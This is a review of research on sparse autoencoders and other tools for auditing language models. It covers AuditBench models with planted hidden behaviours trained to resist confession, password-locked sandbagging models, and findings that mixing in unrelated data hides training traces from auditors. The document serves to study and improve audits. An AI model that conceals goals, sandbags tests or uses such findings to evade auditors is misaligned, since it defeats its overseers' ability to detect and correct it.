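With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needs no access to the model's internals. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, the target continues each one as plain text rather than as a chatbot's reply, and the agent reads all the results. Two similar tools also did well. One, which has the target write the user's side of the conversation, reached 53.2%. The other, which supplies the first words of the target's reply, reached 51.6%. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of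 model.

However, the best tool's success rate, which averaged 58.0%, varied greatly with how the models were trained. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger, so its average on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may well write something similar when asked to continue a text, so the tool partly exploits how the researchers planted the behaviour. On the hardest models, which combined training on conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the agent do worse.

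### When latents pointed the right way

The strongest result for SAEs in AuditBench came from a model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained this version on documents and given it the weaker training against confession. The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. The tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias showed.

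If the SAE made no difference, the nine successes in 32 runs would favour it at least this strongly about 0.8% of the time. That is unlikely for any one model, but the researchers chose their example from 56. They had also tuned the filter for the SAE's output on 12 models, including this one. The agent's line of questioning is better evidence that the latents helped. Other tools helped more, though. The agent succeeded in 15 runs with the best black-box tool and in 14 with activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations.

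On one of the models that hardcode test answers, the SAE tool also listed a latent closely related to the planted behaviour, described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked what the model does when a problem has no solution. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer.

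A simple calculation shows why it matters where an investigation breaks down. For an SAE to lead an agent to a behaviour, three things have to happen:

P(success) = P(a latent exists) × P(the agent sees it, if it exists) × P(the agent draws the right conclusion, if it sees it)

If the three steps have invented success probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the overall chance of success is 10%. A perfect dictionary would raise it only to 12.5%, while doubling the agent's chance of drawing the right conclusion would raise it to 20%. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence of a bad dictionary unless we know that the other two steps went well.

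There is good reason to think that AuditBench did not give SAEs a fair test. The agent cannot choose which conversation to apply the SAE tool to, because the tool always uses the same general-purpose prompts. If a behaviour appears only in particular circumstances, the relevant latent may never become active. The tool also lists the most active latents, not those whose activity differs most from the original Llama's, so ordinary latents can crowd out the ones that planting changed. Goodfire trained the dictionary on the original Llama, so it could have latents for the ingredients of a planted behaviour, such as regulation, but could not have learned anything new that the planting created.

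Agents also made poor use of black-box evidence. In one case, summaries of the target's conversations plainly described a model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, but the agent mistook this for flattery. In another setting, the agent could have the target continue plain text but had to write the openings itself, and in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. The same kind of access produced the best results in the benchmark when a helper model wrote the openings. SAEs might also help more if their output were presented in a form agents could use more easily, although the researchers had already filtered that output in several rounds. They think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

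Some readers took a harsher view in the comments on Sheshadri and colleagues' post announcing AuditBench. One noted that the researchers had trained the models to resist questioning but not interpretability tools, which should have given those tools an edge. Since the tools still mostly failed to beat black-box ones, the commenter counted the results as meaningful evidence against interpretability for auditing. Another agreed about current methods but thought that much better ones might exist, because researchers have explored so few of the possibilities. SAEs failed for more than one reason. The dictionary lacked the key concept in the reward-model game, but on the model that hardcodes test answers, a relevant latent was visible to the agent, which did not work out what it meant.

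### Searching when the answer is known

It is much easier to recognise a useful latent after learning what the model was hiding. This problem arose in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), where sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Two of the models in the game, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The investigators did not use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers applied Goodfire's dictionary to both models afterwards, when they already knew the answer.

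Some of the findings look incriminating. Latents related to programming errors, hedging and refusal were among the most active, and they appeared more often in Cedar and Oak than in the original Llama. Another latent, described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", was more active in Cedar on the tests than in ordinary chat. This difference was larger than in the original Llama, or in Cedar when the prompt included the password.

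But the second latent was not among the most active, so an investigator reading from the top of the list would have missed it. The difference showed up only after the researchers adjusted for Cedar's unusually low activity in ordinary chat, and it correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. They also compared Cedar with models that the investigators did not have during the game. When they ran the original Llama on the tests, its most active latent concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. An investigator could easily have mistaken this for a sign that a normal model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues remain divided about whether SAEs would have helped during the game, and caution that success in hindsight is not strong evidence that the investigators could have won.

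Hindsight can make irrelevant latents look like evidence. Suppose a dictionary has 20 latents whose descriptions relate to making mistakes, and each independently has a 25% chance of being more active on the tests for some innocent reason. The chance that at least one is more active is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. A researcher who already knows that the model sandbags will almost certainly find a latent that seems to confirm it. An investigator who doesn't know would find equally suggestive latents for flattery, secret loyalties and every other suspected behaviour, and could not tell which behaviour the model actually has.

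AuditBench has a milder version of this problem. Because running the agent is expensive, Sheshadri and colleagues used a quicker check while developing their tools. A language model that is told the planted behaviour judges whether a tool's output is strong evidence for it. They told this judge to reject hints too subtle for an auditor to notice while scanning many outputs, but it still has to imagine not knowing the answer, which people and language models may both do badly. If the judge overrates the evidence, that may explain some of the gap between tools and agents.

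### Traces of the planting

Planting can also make a behaviour too easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that they or other researchers had altered by training them on a single narrow subject. One had learned false facts about baking cakes, and another had learned to love cats. Minder and colleagues ran each altered model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the subject. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activation from the altered model's and averaged the result over all the texts:

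d = average of (altered activation − original activation)

They then found the words closest to d. They also added d to the altered model's activations while the model wrote replies. For the cake model, the closest words included "Culinary", and with d added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking methods. The difference revealed the subject even though none of the web texts were about cakes.

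An agent based on GPT-5 received results from the activation differences and could send five messages to the models. It correctly identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the 33 models, and for 82% when it could send no messages. The best agent without the activation differences could send 50 messages but did so for only 39% of the models.

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, the model can improve by slightly favouring cakes on every input. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation along d with the original model's value. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the cake-style training data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no trace. Mixing in unrelated text weakened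 the traces considerably. When half the training data was unrelated text, none of the agents averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the general subject. But mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well.

An investigator can win some auditing games by detecting traces of the model's recent training on a narrow subject. A behaviour that emerged gradually from varied training might leave no similar traces, so a win in these games is weak evidence that a tool would find such a behaviour. Failure is more informative, because a tool that misses a behaviour despite these traces seems unlikely to do better without them.

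Planting can also put SAEs at a disadvantage, so this argument has less force against them. AuditBench used a dictionary trained before the planting, whereas a developer auditing a new model could train one on the finished model, with any unwanted behaviour already in place. The SAE tool also did not compare the altered model with the original, so it made little use of the traces that Minder and colleagues found revealing. Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find by comparing the two models but unusually hard to find with a dictionary made for the original.

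### Whose idea the behaviour was

Auditing games are also limited to behaviours that a designer has already thought of, even though the investigator doesn't know what they are. Many of AuditBench's behaviours are familiar worries about AI, including flattery, giving in to users who are wrong, invented citations and secret loyalties. An agent can guess these from general knowledge and test each guess by chatting with the model. In odder cases, one model grows increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

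The model that favours Anthropic's researchers comes closest to a real surprise. It behaves normally with everyone else, so an agent that does not think of Anthropic will see nothing unusual. The agent rarely found this behaviour through chat, and no interpretability tool helped. When a tool had the target write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the behaviour had been planted. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the target treats people from different companies. The clue came from the model rather than from a list of common worries, as it should in a discovery task. But it may also have come from the planting, since the model was reproducing the kind of user that appeared in its training.

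Success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) chose three interpretability tools because they had helped in earlier auditing games, but none helped an agent predict what drives unplanted behaviours.

AuditBench also led to the discovery of a behaviour that no one had anticipated. As a quality check, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model read 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations and look for odd behaviour other than the planted kind. It found that some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message as well. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger training against confession. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the data for that training, where about 11% of the examples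 had a user's message in place of the model's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The language model found the behaviour by reading transcripts, without an SAE. An agent that reported it during an audit would have received no credit, because it was not the planted behaviour.

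## Discovery in real data and models, where no answer is known

Researchers can score an auditing game because someone planted the answer. With real texts and ordinary models, no answer is known, so they instead check whether a proposed finding holds on data the method has not seen. This lets them try SAEs on genuine discovery tasks, but they can't measure how much the SAEs missed.

### From headlines to hypotheses

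*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method that takes a collection of texts with an outcome for each one and returns a list of plain-language concepts that may predict the outcome. Movva, Peng and colleagues applied it to news headlines with the clicks they drew, restaurant reviews with star ratings, and speeches in the US Congress with the speaker's party. The method has three steps, followed by a test.

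The first step uses an OpenAI model to turn each text into a single embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers, and trains a TopK SAE on these embeddings. The SAE has only about a thousand latents because it needs to cover one collection of texts, not all of language.

The second step picks the latents that predict the outcome. Let y be the list of outcomes for N texts and Z the table of latent activities, with a row for each text. A standard procedure called the lasso finds the list of coefficients β that minimizes

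(1/N)||y − Zβ||² + λ||β||₁

The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the researchers adjust λ until exactly 20 latents remain. (For yes-or-no outcomes, a classification error replaces the squared one.)

The third step is to name those 20 latents. For each latent, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then proposes a concept that appears only in the first ten. GPT-4o does this three times, and the researchers keep the concept that best separates strongly activating from weakly activating texts in a further set.

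In the test, a smaller language model reads held-out texts and marks which of the 20 concepts each contains. A regression that includes all 20 concepts together then tests which ones predict the outcome. A concept counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025, the usual 0.05 divided by 20. The test does not use the latents, so it measures only whether the descriptions predict the outcome.

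Movva and colleagues also prove that a good description of a predictive latent must itself be predictive. Let S be the difference between the average outcome of texts with a property and texts without it, ignoring the sign. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

|S(description) − S(latent)| ≤ (1 − m)/q

Here m is the lower of two shares: the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. The number q is the lower of the share of all texts that lack the concept and the share that don't activate the latent. If a latent has S = 0.3, m = 0.9 and q = 0.95, the bound is about 0.11, so the description's S must be at least 0.19.

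In practice the guarantee is loose. The descriptions matched their latents with an average F1 of 0.84, which would put the bound at 0.16 or more. All but one of the significant headline concepts had an S of 0.16 or less, so the held-out test is necessary.

The table gives the number of significant concepts out of 20 for each collection. All four methods receive the outcome but no concept labels.

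| Method | Source of candidate concepts | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE latents | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | Neurons of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model shown texts with their outcomes | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

Headlines that mention being surprised or shocked drew more clicks, for example, and headlines with a question for the reader drew fewer. A concept that repeats another adds little to the regression, so the count is higher when the concepts are varied. HypoGeniC predicted review ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did, but it used concepts such as disappointment with the overall experience, which largely restate the rating. Three researchers also rated the headline and speech concepts. They judged 23 of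 the 30 significant concepts from HypotheSAEs both helpful and interpretable, compared with seven for the next-best method.

To find out what the SAE contributed, Movva and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Selecting 20 numbers directly from the embeddings gave 30 significant concepts out of 60, and no other substitute did better. Predictive accuracy hardly changed, at 0.717 with the SAE and 0.706 without it. But descriptions matched what they described much better with the SAE, with an F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.64 for the best substitute. So the SAE added little predictive information, as the probing results would suggest, but it divided the information into pieces that a language model could name.

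The comparison favored the baselines in one way, because they could use up to 50 times as much money and time. On the speeches, HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while NLParam took 15 hours and cost $70. But HypoGeniC's ideas came from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model than the one that named the latents. Movva and colleagues also justify their method partly by the small number of examples a language model can consider at once, and newer models can consider more.

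### Predictive for the wrong reason

A concept can pass the held-out test and still be of no interest to a researcher. The strongest positive predictor of a Republican speech was "I ask unanimous consent", a stock phrase for managing the chamber's business. Republicans held the majority in that Congress, which probably explains the association.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, changed the selection step of HypotheSAEs to deal with such cases. The researcher names a covariate, a property whose influence they want to set aside, such as whether a speech is about procedure or policy. For example, suppose Republicans give 700 of 1,000 procedural speeches and 400 of 1,000 policy speeches, and the phrase appears in half of the procedural speeches, regardless of party, and in no policy speeches. Then 70%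 of speeches with the phrase are Republican, compared with 50% of those without it. Among procedural speeches alone, the figure is 70% with or without the phrase, so the difference disappears.

Their main method makes this comparison for every latent at once. It takes each latent's activity and each outcome, subtracts the average for texts with the same covariate value, and runs the lasso on what is left. It also gives texts from rare groups more weight so that large groups don't dominate the result.

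The researchers tested this on summaries of Congressional bills, using two sets that differed in known subtopics. The differences to recover concerned social policy, which they made progressively rarer in one set. At the rarest setting, the ordinary lasso reached an F1 of 0.23, no better than splitting texts at random and asking a language model to describe the difference. The new method reached 0.53, and a language model shown examples of the right contrast reached 0.68. Asking a language model to compare samples of the bills, with or without the covariate labels, gave 0.09 or less.

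Subtracting averages fails if a difference runs in opposite directions in two groups, for example if one party favoured a topic before 2011 and the other did afterwards. To handle this case, Xu and colleagues let the lasso also select the product of a latent and the covariate, which raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.58.

The evidence from real data is more limited. The old and new methods found mostly the same concepts in the Congress speeches and a set of mathematics lessons, and each found only five that the other did not. Two experts per collection rated the new method's five at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness and the old method's five at 2.5. Procedural talk was still prominent in both methods' lists for Congress.

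Conditional generation is partly a known-concept task and partly a discovery task, because the researcher has to anticipate the misleading concept but not the finding. Xu and colleagues point out that their methods cannot discover which covariates matter, so the methods don't help an auditor who never suspects that procedure is distorting the results.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes a different approach that would remove the choice of 20 latents. It treats training an SAE on outside text as the hypothesis-generation stage, so the whole dictionary exists before anyone looks at the new data, and researchers can test all of its concepts together.

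### What one model writes and another does not

The same approach works on the output of AI models. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collect the replies of two or more models to the same prompts and run them through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has a public dictionary of 65,536 latents. For each latent, they compute the share of each model's replies that activate it, then keep the latents whose shares differ most between models. A language model turns these into a few hypotheses, and another checks every reply for the proposed behaviour. Because the method needs only text, it can compare models whose weights are secret.

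Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models, and invited the user to continue 46 points more often. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those from two baselines in which a language model compared the replies directly. The baselines also used two to eight times as many tokens.

Jiang and colleagues also searched for pairs of concepts that unexpectedly occur together. Their measure, for latents i and j, is normalized pointwise mutual information:

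NPMI = log[p(i and j)/(p(i)p(j))] / −log p(i and j)

Here p is the share of texts on which a latent, or both latents, are active. The measure is 0 for latents that are active independently and 1 for latents that are only active together, even if that happens in ten texts out of a thousand. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only pairs whose descriptions differ in meaning. When they hid ten made-up texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, the SAE recovered the planted pairs. A language model that read the whole collection found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

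This search also found something unexpected in the training data of Tulu-3, an openly documented language model. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts tended to occur with latents for hope in the replies. The researchers read the texts and saw that many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3's developers had included the phrase in the format they gave the model that wrote these answers.

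Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to test whether Tulu-3 had picked up the habit. It had, and problems with several parts and a character triggered the phrase, sometimes even when they were about programming. A related Llama model that had not trained on this data never used it. The habit is harmless, but the case meets all the requirements of a discovery task, because nobody on the team had named the concept beforehand, their language-model baseline did not find it, and the new prompts confirmed it in the model itself.

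However, the SAE's advantage in comparing models did not last. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) adapted Jiang and colleagues' method and compared it with a better language-model baseline. In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, a clustering program groups recurring differences, and the language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis. Both methods used 1,000 real user prompts.

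Kempf and colleagues scored the hypotheses on the replies to 500 other prompts. For each hypothesis h and prompt i, a judge gives a verdict J of 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the model that h names, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if it does not distinguish them. Two scores follow:

frequency(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / (number of prompts)

accuracy(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

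Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, the difference in how often the two models show the behaviour. In terms of these verdicts, the score equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but in the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor would care much more about the first if the behaviour were dangerous. In one experiment, a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice on only 3.4% of the prompts, but the hypothesis was right about the model every time.

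The SAE and the baseline performed almost equally in all three experiments, both on the two scores and on ratings of how interesting their hypotheses were. However, they found different things. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the baseline found that the newer one organizes information in tables, while the SAE found that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to make tables. A direct count confirmed an undocumented rise in tables from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies. With the financial-advice model, only the baseline detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE detected patterns specific to finance, such as the promotion of aggressive growth strategies.

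A stronger baseline removed the advantage, as in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*. This does not overturn the Tulu-3 result, because Kempf and colleagues did not test the search for correlations.

Their remaining experiment used a version of Gemma trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption. Both reported that the replies had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes garbled, which was true but only a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated its assumption in these replies, and that few of the prompts gave it reason to. No method that reads only the replies could have succeeded. A dictionary for the altered model's own activations might have, but the SAE in this experiment belonged to the reader model, which received only text.

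Kempf and colleagues could recognize this failure because they knew what the model had been trained to assume. If the newer Gemini had learned a similar assumption, both methods would have produced the same sensible remarks about tables and equations and received the same good scores.

### Flaws in the researchers' own data

Researchers made some of the most convincing discoveries while working on something else. The question marks that Smith and colleagues noticed in their harmful-intent data came from combining two public datasets, Alpaca for harmless prompts and HarmBench for harmful ones. Latents also revealed other differences between the two, such as prompts that end in brackets.

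Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in CoLA, a set of English sentences that people have labeled as grammatical or not. One latent in a million-latent dictionary seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but it predicted CoLA's labels only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.76. When the researchers read the sentences where the latent and the labels disagreed, they found many that CoLA marked as grammatical but plainly were not. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 of CoLA's sentences. The majority vote disagreed with CoLA's label on 25% of them, compared with 13% in an earlier check with human readers.

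An ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels still disagreed with many of the wrong ones, and reading those disagreements reveals the problem just as well. But on the mislabelled sentences alone, the latent agreed with the three models considerably more often than the probe did, perhaps because the probe had partly learned the errors from its training labels.

The same happened with a set of texts written by people or by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often ended in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was also most active on punctuation.

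These baselines weaken the case for SAEs more than the case for interpretability. Marks thinks reading what a probe responds to is arguably an interpretability technique itself, so in this case most of the credit shifts from SAEs to another interpretability technique. Smith and colleagues think simpler methods could probably also have found the question marks they found, given more time, so an SAE may make a flaw easier to notice without being the only way to find it. We can't calculate a success rate from these results, because nobody knows how many flaws in the 113 probing data sets both methods missed.

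### Unexpected behaviour and its causes

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline, CHIVE, to find odd behaviour in ordinary models and explain it by experiment. It starts with thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collects 30 replies to each from the model under study. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags behaviour that seems unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in different ways, collecting 30 new replies after each edit and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge decides whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs a dollar or two.

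In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 replies Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, such mistakes appeared in 1 of 30 replies. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

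CHIVE is a discovery method that uses no interpretability tools. From 4,714 prompts, it produced 1,408 usable investigations of Gemma behaviours that nobody had planted or listed in advance. This took a good deal of human judgement. With written criteria alone, the screening model flagged dull and repetitive cases, so the researchers had to supply 185 examples of what counts as interesting.

They then used the results to test SAEs, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles. A predictor agent reads the original conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. One example is the claim that renaming the parameters would cause at least a 30-percentage-point change in how often Gemma misstates the range. The true claims describe edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points, and the false ones describe edits that changed it by at most 15. The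 false claims are hard to rule out because the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying.

With a tool, the predictor can also make up to five requests for information about the model's activations. A request to the SAE covers up to 32 tokens and returns the 15 most active latents on each token, with a description of each latent. The table shows the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
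|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools, including the SAE, made Gemini clearly worse. The result held for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for different limits on requests and tokens. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, but this didn't help.

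The interpretability tools did affect the predictions. They changed between 8 and 16% of Opus's answers, mostly to say that an edit would make no difference, and these changes corrected about as many errors as they introduced. In one conversation, Gemma had to request information about a Twitch channel. The user hadn't named one, and Gemma used "xqc", which it had copied from the default value of an unrelated tool. Without the NLA, the predictor noticed where the name came from. With the NLA, it wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, because xQc is a famous streamer and the NLA's descriptions were full of famous streamers.

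Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the NLA's output, which is easier to read than an SAE's. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. They suggest that narrow training makes planted behaviours stand out, because the tools report a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can read it without the tools.

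### Proposing a cause and choosing between causes

How much this counts against SAEs as discovery tools depends on the predictor's task. The predictor was given a claim that specified what Gemma did wrong and which feature of the prompt might be responsible, so the concept was an input, in Peng and colleagues' terms. A tool that is useless for judging whether parameter names matter might still lead someone to consider them. The investigating agent did have to think of parameter names, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test whether an SAE would have helped it do so, or helped the screening model notice the behaviour.

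Karvonen and colleagues anticipate this objection and doubt that coming up with causes is the hard part. They tested this on four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for five guesses, ten times. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. They expect that a leading model can nearly always reach a roughly correct explanation of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses.

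This is a serious challenge to the argument for discovery, because it suggests that any good language model can do what SAEs are supposed to be especially good at. But four cases are few, and the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have made the relevant details more prominent than they were at first. The exercise also starts only after somebody has noticed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept that generating hypotheses is valuable in other work, such as scanning many conversations for anything strange. Jiang and colleagues' search through the Tulu-3 data was work of that kind.

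If the challenge is right, an investigator with a list of 50 plausible causes mainly needs a way to choose among them. For most behaviours in CHIVE, editing the prompt is an easy way to do this, and more reliable than any reading of activations. Karvonen and colleagues had to stop their predictors from editing the prompt because that would have revealed the answer. The tools have not yet improved results on this test, but the researchers hope that tools that do can be trusted where no clean edit exists, for example when a model may be behaving well because it suspects it is being tested but does not say so.

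### Findings that hold and findings that are missing

Movva and colleagues estimate that 45 out of 60 HypotheSAEs proposals hold. They can't estimate what share of the real predictors it finds, because nobody knows how many concepts really predict clicks, ratings or party.

Researchers can only set a lower limit on how many concepts were missed. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 concepts from the speeches instead of 20, 33 were significant. The list of 20 had 15 significant concepts, so it had left out at least 18. Earlier research on the headlines had also missed concepts. A previous study had used a language model to produce five hypotheses from the same data, and all 15 of the significant concepts from HypotheSAEs still predicted clicks after controlling for those five. The earlier study had seemed complete until HypotheSAEs found more, and another method could likewise find concepts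 that HypotheSAEs missed.

To measure omissions directly, researchers go back to concepts that someone has labelled. Movva and colleagues took Wikipedia articles that editors had sorted into topics, marked every article in the five most common topics as positive, and tested whether each method could identify the topics from these marks alone. HypotheSAEs named two of them exactly, including episodes of *The Simpsons*, and came close on the other three. For example, it proposed New York State routes when the topic was roads in the northeastern United States. Its average F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.48 for clustering and 0.15 for each of the other two baselines. On Congressional bills, HypotheSAEs scored 0.67 and clustering 0.65.

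Jiang and colleagues ran a similar check with film genres and tones of voice. Their top latents scored 0.75 and 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 means the latent is related to the right answer and 1 means it matches the answer. These checks are genuine discovery tasks, but the answers are common, clear-cut categories that people had already named, so success on them is little evidence that a method can find rare or less clear-cut ones.

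CHIVE's screening step can leave a lot unmeasured. It drops any behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30% of the replies to a prompt, because 30 samples cannot measure rarer behaviours reliably. A model that gave dangerous advice in 1% of replies would have about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 30 replies, and even then CHIVE would discard the case.

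## How to build a test for concepts nobody thought to label

To score a discovery method, someone has to compare its output with the right answer, and whoever supplies that answer has already thought of the concept. So no test can count how often a method misses concepts that nobody has thought of. Test designers can only hide the answer from the investigator, but that is enough to make the concept unknown in Peng and colleagues' sense. They can do this in several ways, each of which leaves a different part of discovery untested.

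### Hiding labels that already exist

One way is to hide existing labels until the method has run, as Movva and colleagues did with Wikipedia topics. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues did this in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) with DINOv3, a model that computes an activation for each small patch of an image. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations from ordinary photographs, then tested the latents on scenes in which people had marked 151 classes, such as "person" and "toilet". They counted a class as recovered if its best latent reached an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 means the latent ranks every patch of that class above every other patch.

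A standard SAE recovered 26% of the classes. Two older ways of breaking activations into components recovered 8% each, and clustering the patches into 16,384 groups recovered 3%. An SAE that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and limits the number of active latents recovered 58%. But the researchers used the labels both to find the best latent for each class and to choose which trained SAE to report, so these figures measure coverage, not whether an investigator without labels would have noticed the right latents.

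Their experiment on *Heliconius* butterflies is closer to real discovery. Two species have local forms that mimic each other so well that only small details of the wings tell them apart. The researchers trained SAEs on 24,800 butterfly images and ranked the latents by how well each one separated the two species in a mimic pair:

selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

This score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The ranking used the butterflies' names but no labels for wing traits. A biologist on the team then examined the five highest-ranked latents for each of three mimic pairs. In every pair, the top latent and at least two others matched a trait that specialists already use, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing. One latent also exposed a mislabelled specimen.

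The biologist knew the traits in advance and knew that these latents had ranked highest, so some matches may have looked better than they were. Mixing in low-ranked latents, without telling the biologist which were which, would guard against this. In at least one pair, some of the top five latents matched no known trait. They might be noise or a difference that biologists have overlooked, and we cannot tell which from hidden labels.

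Rediscovery also favours concepts that were easy to find the first time. In a third experiment, on photographs of fish, the SAE recovered seven of ten labelled body parts and did better on parts that fill more of the image. An earlier paper, *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, looked for unknown concepts in microscope images, but the examples it highlights are familiar ones such as cell type. When a language model is the investigator, it may also have read the published answers during training.

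### Sealed plants and registered findings

Planting a behaviour in a model creates a test whose answer has not already been published, as long as the auditor has no influence over the choice. An outside team could pick the behaviours, train them into the models and publish a digital fingerprint of the answer file before the audit begins, so that anyone could later check that the answers had not changed. The team could choose at random to avoid testing only for familiar worries about AI. Pairing 200 triggers, such as mentions of rivers, with 200 behaviours, such as shorter replies, gives 40,000 combinations, and nobody has to think of the chosen one beforehand. Sealing the answers does not, however, make the planted behaviours more natural or remove the traces that planting can leave.

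Artificial activations go further because a computer generates the concepts, so the answer key is complete. *SynthSAEBench* used this to show that one SAE design reconstructs activations more accurately by exploiting the overlap between directions, without learning the directions themselves. But artificial directions have no meaning, so they cannot test whether an investigator would recognise a concept or see why it matters.

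When nobody knows the right answer in advance, a finding has to be tested by experiment. The investigator registers the finding and a prediction that follows from it, with a date, and asks another team to run the experiment. Jiang and colleagues did something similar when they tested their Tulu-3 finding with new prompts, but they did not register it first. Registration keeps a record of failures. If an investigator registers 20 findings and 12 hold up, the success rate is 60%. Without registration, the investigator could publish only the 12.

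This is the only one of these designs that can credit a method with finding something entirely new. In January 2026, for example, Goodfire announced that it had used interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, and data from new patients could confirm or refute the finding. Beattie and colleagues leave such work to future collaborations with specialists. Like a held-out test, this design cannot show how much the method missed.

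### What SAEScientist-Bench tells its agents

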